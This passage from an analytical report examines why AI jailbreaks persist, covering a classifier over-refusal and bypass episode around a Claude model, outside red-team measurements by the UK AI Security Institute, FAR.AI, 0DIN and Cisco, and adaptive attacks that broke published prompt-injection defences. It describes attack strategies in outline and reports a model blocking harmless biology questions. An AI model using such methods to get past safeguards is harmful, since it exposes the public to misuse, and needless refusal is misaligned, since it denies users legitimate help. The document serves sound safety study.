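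Without that figure, we can read the 85% in two ways. If the new classifier is as hard to jailbreak as the old one, most of the blocks on biology questions in June and July added no protection. In that case, Anthropic had not reached the best attainable trade-off between protection and helpfulness, and several weeks of work moved it closer. If the new classifier is easier to jailbreak, Anthropic gave up some protection to make the model more useful. Anthropic could also have improved the classifier and given up some protection.

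The kind of change makes the more favourable reading plausible. Questions about blood tests are easy to tell apart from questions about modifying a virus, so a classifier can learn to allow the first without getting worse at catching the second. Retraining had improved Anthropic's early prototype in a similar way. But allowing clinical questions also lets an attacker try to disguise a dangerous request as one of them, whereas a classifier that blocks everything that looks like biology forces the attacker to hide the subject altogether.

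Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Biologists could still use Opus through the fallback in the meantime, while everyone else got the new model sooner. That seems a reasonable trade-off, though it was about timing as much as safety.

### Pliny's claim and the missing universal jailbreak

Soon after the launch, the hacker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what the hacker said were the model's internal instructions.

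Anthropic examined the examples and disputed them, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It said that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the answers and that the rest contained general information from public sources. It is plausible that some answers came from another model, since the system hands blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also said that bypassing the model's own refusals, which is possible with nearly every language model, doesn't switch off the separate classifiers. A wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had bypassed the classifiers to obtain truly dangerous material.

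Only Anthropic could check which model had written each answer, and it had an obvious interest in the result. But screenshots of forbidden-looking text don't prove that the text is accurate or useful. Pliny may have shown that Fable 5's refusal training was easy to defeat without showing that its classifiers were.

The bug-bounty firm 0DIN ran a broader test, trying jailbreaks it already knew on successive models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, where the suspension cut testing short. These counts don't separate jailbreaks that produce a rude joke from those that produce an exploit. Still, Fable 5 seems to have been much harder to jailbreak with old techniques than the models before it.

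None of this amounts to a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said on 12 June and again on 30 June that nobody had found one for Fable 5. In September it said only that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That claim is slightly different because Anthropic's severity ratings also depend on how easily attackers could obtain a technique, so a universal jailbreak that one trusted researcher kept secret might be rated below critical. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or its successors.

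### Testing the three explanations

Under-investment explains some of Fable 5's over-refusal better than it explains the jailbreak that Amazon found. Anthropic brought in the additional staff only in the last month before launch, and it greatly improved the biology classifier within weeks of the model's return. If it had started earlier, it could probably have spared many biology users these over-refusals. In contrast, Anthropic had already paid for thousands of hours of red-teaming, and there is no sign that it knew about the technique Amazon found and ignored it. Under-investment more plausibly explains why the 11 old jailbreaks worked on launch day, if Anthropic knew of them and if they unlocked anything that mattered.

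We can't tell how much of the fall from 91 working jailbreaks to 11 came from better engineering and how much from blocking more requests. Anthropic widened the safety margin at the same time as it added staff, and Fable 5 was also a new model.

The trade-off explanation fits the Amazon bypass well. Anthropic could stop the technique almost completely, but doing so meant blocking more harmless coding work. It had chosen how wide a safety margin to set around cybersecurity, not whether to allow this particular bypass, and a wider margin might have blocked it from the start. Anthropic accepted more false positives after the government made the loss of the whole product, rather than just bad publicity, a consequence of a jailbreak.

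Whether the episode also shows a limit on Anthropic's ability to defend against jailbreaks depends on the standard. Anthropic wanted to prevent attackers from getting abilities they couldn't find elsewhere, and on the public evidence Fable 5 met that standard. The government acted as though even a narrow bypass was unacceptable in a model this powerful. Fable 5 failed that stricter standard, even though Anthropic had used its largest safety margin ever and had a very strong incentive to prevent bypasses.

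Anthropic's statement that full robustness is "probably impossible" only weakly supports the limit explanation. The company benefits if people believe it, and offers no proof. However, it had said the same thing at launch, so it didn't invent the idea to excuse the bypass. In its June statement, the company went further and predicted that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. But "full robustness" means resisting every jailbreak, including those that reveal only what an attacker could get from Claude Haiku 4.5. A company could make the dangerous jailbreaks too difficult for nearly all attackers without ever achieving full robustness.

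## Independent tests by the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI

Most of the evidence about Claude's safeguards comes from Anthropic, which sells the model. Two outside organisations have attacked models from several developers and published the results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its experts need to jailbreak a model. FAR.AI, the research organisation that Adam Gleave runs, tries the same ready-made attacks on every model and counts how many work. The Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, while FAR.AI found none in two of the four models it ranked in July 2026.

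### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests on models released up to October 2025. The Institute's red-teamers, who pose as attackers, looked for universal jailbreaks and found one in every system they tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information about as accurate as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give.

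For some models, though, jailbreaks had become much harder to find. The Institute compared the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the earlier model in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later one took a new jailbreak and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much work. The Institute expects a novice would have needed far longer.

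It doesn't name the two models or say whether the same developer made both, so the 40-fold rise isn't necessarily one company's progress in six months. Some of the rise could come from comparing a developer that takes jailbreaks seriously with one that doesn't. Xander Davies, whose team at the Institute runs these tests, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*.

Davies also said that his team could break one developer's latest model in about 30 minutes, while another's took about five hours. Attack times varied even more by subject. On a single model, the team needed about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. This helps explain why a company can truthfully report strong safeguards on the same day that users post forbidden answers from the model.

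Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, according to the summary of *State of Jailbreaks*. Anyone with the weights can easily remove the refusal training and switch off any separate classifier, and the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. Developers of open models are therefore largely unable to defend them after release, but only because they chose to publish the weights.

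### Effort or intelligence

Davies infers that models became more robust mainly because developers put effort and investment into it, rather than because the models got smarter. When he started in the field, some people expected that smarter models would understand when someone was trying to trick them. To check, the Institute used data from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan, and compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on the science benchmark GPQA. More capable models did slightly better, but differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

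A weak correlation across companies can't rule out that intelligence helps. If some developers of very capable models neglected their safeguards, their results would hide any benefit from capability. GPQA is also a narrow measure, and Davies himself calls it flawed.

The gap between subjects is better evidence because it compares a model with itself, so differences in intelligence can't explain it. The same model was about 30 times harder to break on biology, for which developers had built specific classifiers and extra training, than on other harms. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a more capable model can sometimes be easier to attack, because it may decode a disguised request that a weaker classifier guarding it misses. This is another reason to doubt that capability will solve the problem.

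But effort only partly explains why biology is better defended. The Institute adds that some kinds of misuse overlap less with legitimate work, so they are easier to block without harming ordinary users. The gap between five hours and ten minutes reflects both causes. If a company put as much work into its weakest subjects as it did into biology, its defenses there would probably improve a lot, though perhaps not 30-fold.

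The Institute also found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, even on subjects the developers had tried to protect. These failures look like gaps in coverage, because users didn't have to defeat a safeguard to get an answer.

None of these figures comes with an over-refusal rate, so some of the rise from ten minutes to seven hours could be due to blocking more harmless biology questions rather than to better classifiers.

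Each time the defenders improved, Davies's team developed more sophisticated attacks, and he expects this to continue wherever determined people keep trying. He doesn't conclude that enough effort would stop all jailbreaks, and he told his audience that the field was "a long way from cracking it".

### How FAR.AI built its leaderboard

FAR.AI wanted a measure that was cheaper and more repeatable than an expert's time. It collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them so that software could combine them in more than 100 million valid ways. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of 1,500 of these combinations on each model. Software picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500 from a sense of what tends to work, without tailoring them to any particular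 model.

The researchers tested each combination on 72 harmful requests from each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Half asked for technical information that has little legitimate use, and two outside specialists reviewed each of these. The other half openly stated a harmful aim. The researchers tried to exclude technical requests that would be ordinary without the stated motive, such as a question about buying a gun that mentions a planned shooting. The test therefore focuses on requests that developers should be able to block without much harm to honest users. This selection was less successful in chemistry and explosives, where the specialists disagreed more often about whether a request could be innocent.

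To limit costs, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least half. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, and ran those that again succeeded on at least half on the full set. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in any one domain.

An answer had to pass three automated checks to count as a jailbreak. It had to comply with the request, stay on the subject and contain about half of the harmful details on a prepared list. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave's reason for being so strict was that safe completions often sound agreeable, so a test that only looked for an agreeable opening would count them as jailbreaks.

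Human reviewers checked 600 answers and found that the automated grader had wrongly counted 2.3% of the safe ones as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. The second error matters more because it can push a working jailbreak below the 75% bar. In biology, the grader missed a third of the real jailbreaks. If those misses were random, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% and fall below the bar. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since FAR.AI still found ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. But FAR.AI's biology counts are probably too low.

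The grader's mistakes are less likely to explain the best results, because human reviewers also read 100 answers from each of two models under attack, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real jailbreaks after a second review.

### Hundreds of jailbreaks or none

Timm and colleagues tested these four models in the summer of 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average spending per jailbreak in the random search |
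|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,200 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked as universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, and nearly half did against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers ran both models at their highest reasoning setting, which generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also had no universal jailbreaks.

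The dollar figures cover payments for using the models, assuming the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They exclude labour and the effort of replacing banned accounts, although Gleave thinks bans do little at present because resellers make new accounts easy to get. The figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting a criminal's budget.

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, meaning what FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and several of those found may be minor variations on the same idea. The researchers therefore also estimated what someone would spend on finding a first reliable jailbreak in a particular domain. In outline, the calculation is

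cost = price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination

They assumed a thrifty attacker who tests each combination on eight requests and only then confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. These are their estimates:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
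| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Cybersecurity | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |

An attacker who skips the quick screening would spend far more, from $719 to $954 on Grok and from $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini outside biology. The models rank in the same order under every version of the calculation, but the amounts depend heavily on the assumptions.

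FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, uses the simple averages and puts Grok's weakest domain, cybersecurity, at $24. It also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". The technical report doesn't support that. Its $58 figure is for a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and neither the random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

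Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct. Gleave discussed two studies with conflicting results on how much jailbreaking worsens a model's answers. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that accuracy fell by up to 92% when they jailbroke a model trained to refuse maths questions, but researchers at Anthropic later found almost no loss in the newest models. Gleave advises against assuming that jailbroken models will be less capable.

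### What $14,200 means when nothing was found

The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound based on the size of FAR.AI's search. If three in every 1,000 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all only about 5% of the time. So after 1,000 failures, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than three in 1,000 work. An attacker choosing combinations at random would therefore need to try at least 333 on average. At a hypothetical $43 per test, the search would cost about $14,300.

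If twice as many attempts had failed, the bound would have roughly doubled, even though the model was no more robust. The bound is the same for Grok 4.5 on biology as for Claude Fable 5, so we can't use it to tell which of the two is harder to break there. It applies only to attackers who search the way FAR.AI did. A skilled attacker with a new idea might succeed after spending much less, or spend more and still fail.

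FAR.AI describes the gap between the weakest and strongest models as more than a hundredfold, which is right if we compare $58 with $14,200. With the estimates for a thrifty attacker, the gap in the typical domain is still very large, at least 87-fold for Grok and 36-fold for Gemini.

### A minimum standard and the claim of choice

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no easily found combination of these common techniques reliably gets dangerous help from their models. Timm and colleagues say that a model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but one that fails it could be safer with defences that other companies already use and have described publicly. They recommend several layers, including classifiers on requests and answers and monitors that read the model's reasoning.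 Gleave would choose a reasoning monitor first, because even a jailbroken model tends to write down the harmful thing it is about to do.

The announcement concludes that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." There is strong evidence for this in the case of the attacks on the leaderboard. Other developers' models withstood all of them, and every model identified almost all of the chemistry and explosives requests as harmful and refused them when the researchers asked plainly. The weaknesses were also cheap to find. Based on FAR.AI's averages, the whole random search cost roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. It exposed the same weak domains as the expert did, and either company could have run such a search before release.

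xAI's two models show priorities even more clearly. The expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as its predecessor or more. xAI seems to have fixed the subject that developers and governments worry about most and left the rest for later.

Models refused openly malicious requests almost every time when no jailbreak was used, but jailbreaks got those requests through almost as easily as purely technical ones. This is surprising because stated malicious intent is an obvious warning sign. Gleave's charitable explanation is that developers don't bother to train models to respond to stated intent, since an attacker can leave it out. He also considers a less charitable explanation, that this is an easy improvement nobody has made.

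If developers leave jailbreaks unfixed by choice, the reason could be under-investment in defenses or a trade-off with helpfulness. FAR.AI's test scored only answers to harmful requests, so it didn't measure any loss of helpfulness. Claude Fable 5's unusually wide safety margin might in principle be why it passed, but a developer evidently doesn't need that much over-refusal to withstand these attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 also passed, and it answered the harmless biology questions that Fable 5 wouldn't.

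For chemical and nuclear weapons, this makes under-investment the most likely explanation for Grok's and Gemini's results. Anthropic's newest weapons classifier flags only about 0.05% of traffic, so an equally good one would hardly affect xAI's or Google's users. The explanation is less clear for cybersecurity, because blocking attacks also blocks legitimate programmers, and xAI or Google may have been less willing than Anthropic to inconvenience them.

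Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work, so neither company could have caught up quickly. The public part of that work began in May 2025, when Anthropic deployed its classifiers, and OpenAI deployed its own layered defences that July.

Uneven safeguards also weaken the incentive to build good ones. An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok, so Anthropic's extra false positives protect the public less than they would if every leading model were equally hard to break. A shared minimum standard would help if companies had to meet it.

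### Why a model can pass one test and fail the other

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies a refusal, changes the attempt and tries again, because running such a search for every model and request would have been too expensive. Some of its combinations include a second message, but that message is the same whatever the model answers. Timm and colleagues say adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The Institute's experts could spend hours on one model and invent new attacks.

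A model can withstand all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations and still be jailbroken by a patient expert, as GPT-5.6 Sol was. FAR.AI's leaderboard test found no universal jailbreak for it, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that someone found one that got it to help with cyberattacks. 0DIN's 91 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 are also consistent with FAR.AI's count of zero, because 0DIN didn't require jailbreaks to be universal.

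Cisco, the networking company, measured how much fixed attacks can miss. It tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single messages and nearly 7,000 attacks that developed over a conversation, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). About 18% of the single messages and 73% of the longer attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The success rate rose from a few per cent to nearly 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from a few per cent to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's models. These rates are for individual attacks, so they don't show whether any of the models had a universal jailbreak.

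The order of the models changed too. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single messages but had the lowest rate, about 8%, on longer attacks. A leaderboard built on fixed prompts may therefore rank models with similar scores incorrectly. An error is less likely when the difference is as large as 385 against zero. In Cisco's longer attacks, models from xAI and Google again did much worse than Anthropic's.

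One of Cisco's results clearly shows a trade-off. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast failed against 88% of the longer attacks in its default setting, which answers without reasoning first. Turning reasoning on roughly halved that rate. xAI accepted a less robust model by making the faster, cheaper setting the default.

### Results since July 2026

FAR.AI sent its full findings to the developers before publication so they could correct errors and fix the weaknesses. Neither xAI nor Google appears to have replied publicly or published comparable figures. All four developers have since released newer models, which the July results don't cover.

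There are signs that xAI's defenses have improved. The security company F5 publishes an index of model security (higher is better). F5 Labs' *adversarial tales* (2026) reports that Grok 4.3 scored 16.25 in July, far below Claude Sonnet 5 at 93.08. A later edition, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, puts Grok 4.7 in third place with 93.31. If the two scores are comparable, xAI closed most of the gap within a few versions, which would fit well with under-investment as the explanation for the earlier weakness. But F5 sells security products, and its index doesn't test for universal jailbreaks or measure whether Grok 4.7 also refuses more harmless requests.

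In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon had the best prompt injection result, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. This makes it harder to believe that Google lacks the skill to defend its models, but it doesn't show that Google fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found, because resisting hidden instructions is different from refusing a harmful user. In the same tracker, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, as the Institute's experts had seen a year earlier.

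In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the Institute was evaluating the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon and its safeguards, but he gave no results, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The Institute depends on developers for access to models before release. In September it had published a letter saying that Anthropic let no organisation outside the United States use Claude Mythos 5.1.

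### How much of the problem is difficulty?

Defences vary between developers, and between subjects within one model, which shows that much of today's weakness is avoidable. But poor funding or lack of interest can't easily explain all of it, because the Institute succeeded against every system, including those whose developers tried hardest. OpenAI and Anthropic both worked with Davies's team to find and fix jailbreaks, and the team kept finding more.

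Defences may keep improving for years, making systems harder to break, even if every system can still be broken. The Institute's hardest published case took over seven hours in 2025, and Gleave estimated in 2026 that a determined expert would need weeks to break the best models. These figures suggest that the work required is growing, but they don't make a reliable trend because one is a measurement and the other is an estimate by a different organisation.

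How much work a jailbreak should take depends partly on how long the safeguard has to last. The Institute estimates that open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Once an open model can do the same dangerous thing, an attacker has little reason to try to break a closed model's safeguards. The Institute sees strong safeguards on the leading models as valuable mainly because they delay misuse and give governments and others time to prepare. Seven hours of expert work is a very short delay for a capable group willing to try, but the delay could be long for someone who has to wait for the jailbreak to reach a public forum.

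## Image classifiers, Go programs and published defences

Researchers have spent years trying to protect image classifiers and Go programs from attackers. These systems don't decide whether to help someone, so a stronger defence can't make them refuse harmless requests. If attackers can still break them despite this work, the wish to avoid over-refusal can't be the whole reason jailbreaks persist.

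### Training image classifiers against attack

An image classifier gives a picture a label, such as "horse" or "ship". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. With pictures, the change is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers usually test such attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The standard rule lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range.

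A model's ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures it labels correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after the attack has altered them. An undefended model on an early edition of the RobustBench leaderboard (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*) had an ordinary accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero.

The most successful defence has been adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model while training it. The aim is to find the model weights θ that minimise

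average over pictures of [ max over allowed changes δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where x is a picture, y is its correct label and L measures how wrong the model is. For each picture, the training software searches for the most damaging change it can find, adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered picture, and moves on. With the ten-step search that is common on CIFAR-10, a training step takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

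These are leading models from five years, all tested with a standard set of four automated attacks called AutoAttack:

| Year | Robust accuracy (%) | Ordinary accuracy of the same model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04 | 87.14 |
| 2019 | 59.53 | 89.69 |
| 2020 | 65.87 | 91.10 |
| 2021 | 66.10 | 88.74 |
| 2024 | 75.28 | 93.6 |

The first three rows come from RobustBench. The 2021 row comes from *Auto-ART* (2026), which lists only ten models, so that year's best may have been slightly higher. The best model of 2023 reached 71.07%.

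The 2024 model was still the most robust in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* benchmark, published in July 2026, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks an earlier model first, with 73.71%. A stronger attack may have lowered the newer model's score. Either way, robust accuracy rose by about 22 points in the two years to 2020 and by less than 10 in the next four.

Ordinary accuracy also rose over the whole period as researchers found better methods, so the 2018 model wasn't weak simply because someone preferred ordinary accuracy. But many other defences failed, including four on the early RobustBench list that had a robust accuracy below 2%, hardly better than no defence. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, describes a cycle in which researchers propose a defence against one attack, others break it with a different attack, and someone proposes the next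 defence.

### What more computing power would achieve

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether CIFAR-10 remains unsolved because nobody has used enough computing power. They trained models with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial pictures, and fitted formulas to the results. With ideal training pictures, one of these becomes

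loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the model and the training set grow. E never shrinks, so it sets a limit on what scale alone can achieve.

The formulas helped at first. They suggested that earlier models were too large and had been trained on too few pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues corrected for this and, with the same amount of training computation, beat the previous record by about a percentage point using a model less than a third of the size. With more computation they reached 73.71%.

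But they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level with present methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips available at the time. Their record model needed somewhat more than 10²¹. The forecast extends a curve by a factor of several hundred million, so it could easily be wrong, and better methods can change the curve. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) soon raised their model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% without retraining, by blocking small variations in its internal signals that attackers could exploit and the model hardly needed. This used almost no extra computation and barely changed ordinary accuracy.

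Part of the missing 10% comes from a fault in the test. Three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the best model, and could no longer reliably see the labelled object in 727 of them. In some, the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else. If people classified all the other test pictures correctly, they would average about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Leaving out the 727 pictures raises the model's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The model is therefore closer to human performance than it appears from the headline figures, but a gap of 17 points remains.

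### Robustness can cost accuracy

A defence can make an image classifier less accurate on ordinary images, much as it can make a language model over-refuse. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable in a simple artificial case.

Suppose a classifier must predict whether a label is +1 or −1. It gets one strong clue, which equals the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak clues. Each weak clue is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted 0.03 from zero towards the correct label. One weak clue is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a shift of 0.03 is easy to detect. A classifier that uses this average is right more than 99% of the time.

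If an attacker moves every clue by 0.06, the average of the weak clues points to the wrong label, and the classifier is right less than 1% of the time. The strong clue is always +1 or −1, so moving it by 0.06 doesn't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

More generally, Tsipras and colleagues show that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of e can have a robust accuracy of at most

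p/(1 − p) × e

where p is the reliability of the strong clue. With p at 0.95, this is 19 times e. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict comes from the clues themselves.

Real pictures may be different, since people recognise horses both accurately and robustly. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the conflict between accuracy and robustness to shortcuts, which are patterns that occur alongside a label in the training data but don't make it correct. According to the paper, a model that relied on the real causes would stay accurate when the shortcuts failed, but discouraging shortcuts often lowers accuracy on familiar data.

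Defended models lose accuracy in practice. Bunzel compared 186 defended models with undefended ones. On CIFAR-10 under the standard rule, the defended models were 7.6 points less accurate on average than undefended models of the same or a similar design. Only two models in the benchmark beat their undefended counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

Image classifiers aren't a perfect comparison, because defending them can also reduce their accuracy. But these researchers were trying to set records for robustness, and many accepted large losses of accuracy to do it. The 98 defended models in that CIFAR-10 comparison were on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended model, and their robust accuracy still averaged only 53%.

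### Three defences for a Go program

The board game Go is a better test, because a perfect player would be the best at both ordinary play and defence. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean, Gleave and colleagues, 2024) states that there is no fundamental trade-off between the two.

KataGo, released in 2019, was the strongest Go program with openly available code. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) points out that many enthusiasts and professionals used it for years without exploiting its worst weakness. The paper describes a second program, called an adversary, trained purely to beat KataGo. The adversary won 97% of games by getting KataGo to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring, but it was otherwise so weak that human amateurs could beat it.

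Tseng and colleagues tested three defences:

1. KataGo's developer added positions from the ring attack to the program's training. They made up a few tenths of a percent of its practice games.
2. The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat it and KataGo then learned to beat that adversary. In these rounds, 18% of KataGo's practice games were against the adversary.
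3. They trained a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original design was to blame.

For each defended program, they then trained new adversaries. These are some of the results, where search means the number of simulated lines of play that the defended program examines before each move:

| Defended program | Search per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the defended program's |
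|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo in May 2024, added positions | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo in May 2024, added positions | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, last adversary in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
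| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

KataGo is superhuman even with a search of just 64 visits per move, so the adversaries were beating very strong versions. The 467% figure includes the compute used to train the older adversary that the researchers started from, which makes it weaker evidence that the defence worked. Adapting that adversary took about 409 days on one GPU, compared with 563 for the vision transformer itself.

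The defences helped. The separately trained adversary in the table won only 4% of games when the defended program searched 4,096 lines. But attackers could update an old adversary cheaply. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two new adversaries to the training data. The researchers then beat the May version by training an older adversary for about 293 more GPU-days, which would cost about $7,000 at $1 per GPU-hour.

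The nine-round defence is the closest Go equivalent to a developer accepting more over-refusal. The researchers were willing to weaken KataGo's ordinary play to make it more robust, and the defended version lost 66% of its games against the undefended 2022 version when both used the same amount of search. New adversaries still beat the defended version. The limit explanation predicts this pattern, at least for the methods the researchers tried.

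A robust Go program may still be possible. An amateur who knows the ring attack can defend against it nearly every time, so a defence exists that the programs haven't learned. Tseng and colleagues suspect this is because the programs learn by playing against copies of themselves. They also found that training KataGo to beat any one known adversary took little computation. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them, so a faster way of generating varied attacks might eventually give defenders the advantage.

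*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a network that combines the two designs. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust than a standard network of similar size but still vulnerable to ring positions.

### Twelve published defences for language models

Researchers have also published many defences for language models, often with near-perfect results against a fixed list of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 of these defences with adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

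Most of the 12 defences had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which add instructions or markers to what the model reads, let through as few as 1% of a standard set of fixed attacks. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the reported figure was 2%. The adaptive attacks did far better:

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
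|---|---|---|
| Added instructions or markers | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Added instructions or markers | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check hidden from the attacker | MELON | 95% |
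| Check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Nasr and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank the defences, because they tested different defences on different tasks. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. In the subset of tests that compared the participants with an automated attack, the participants together broke every defence, while the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time.

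Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly for jailbreaks. The others protect against prompt injection, so they don't have to judge whether a user's request is harmful. They still failed about as badly, which suggests that disagreement over what models should refuse isn't the main difficulty.

Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office messages, and Nasr and colleagues say the detectors couldn't have caught them without wrongly blocking many more harmless messages.

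### Defences that have done better

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports a defence that trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, somewhat like the nine rounds in Go. On one base model, it cut the success rates of three established jailbreak methods from 45–62% to 7–25%. That is a large improvement, but the jailbreak methods were general-purpose, and Nasr and colleagues wouldn't count this as a full test unless someone also adapted the attacks to the new defence.

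Some newer defences against prompt injection don't rely on detecting malicious text. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences with an automated attacker that adapts to each one. The most robust were CaMeL and ROPE, which restrict where a model may get the details of an action. Such a rule could let an assistant send email only to addresses that came from the user, so it couldn't use an address from an attacker's web page, however persuasive the page was.

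This seems unlikely to stop jailbreaks. The system can trust the user and distrust the web page in a prompt injection, but the user is the attacker in a jailbreak. The harm is also usually in the answer itself, so the system still has to judge what the text means.

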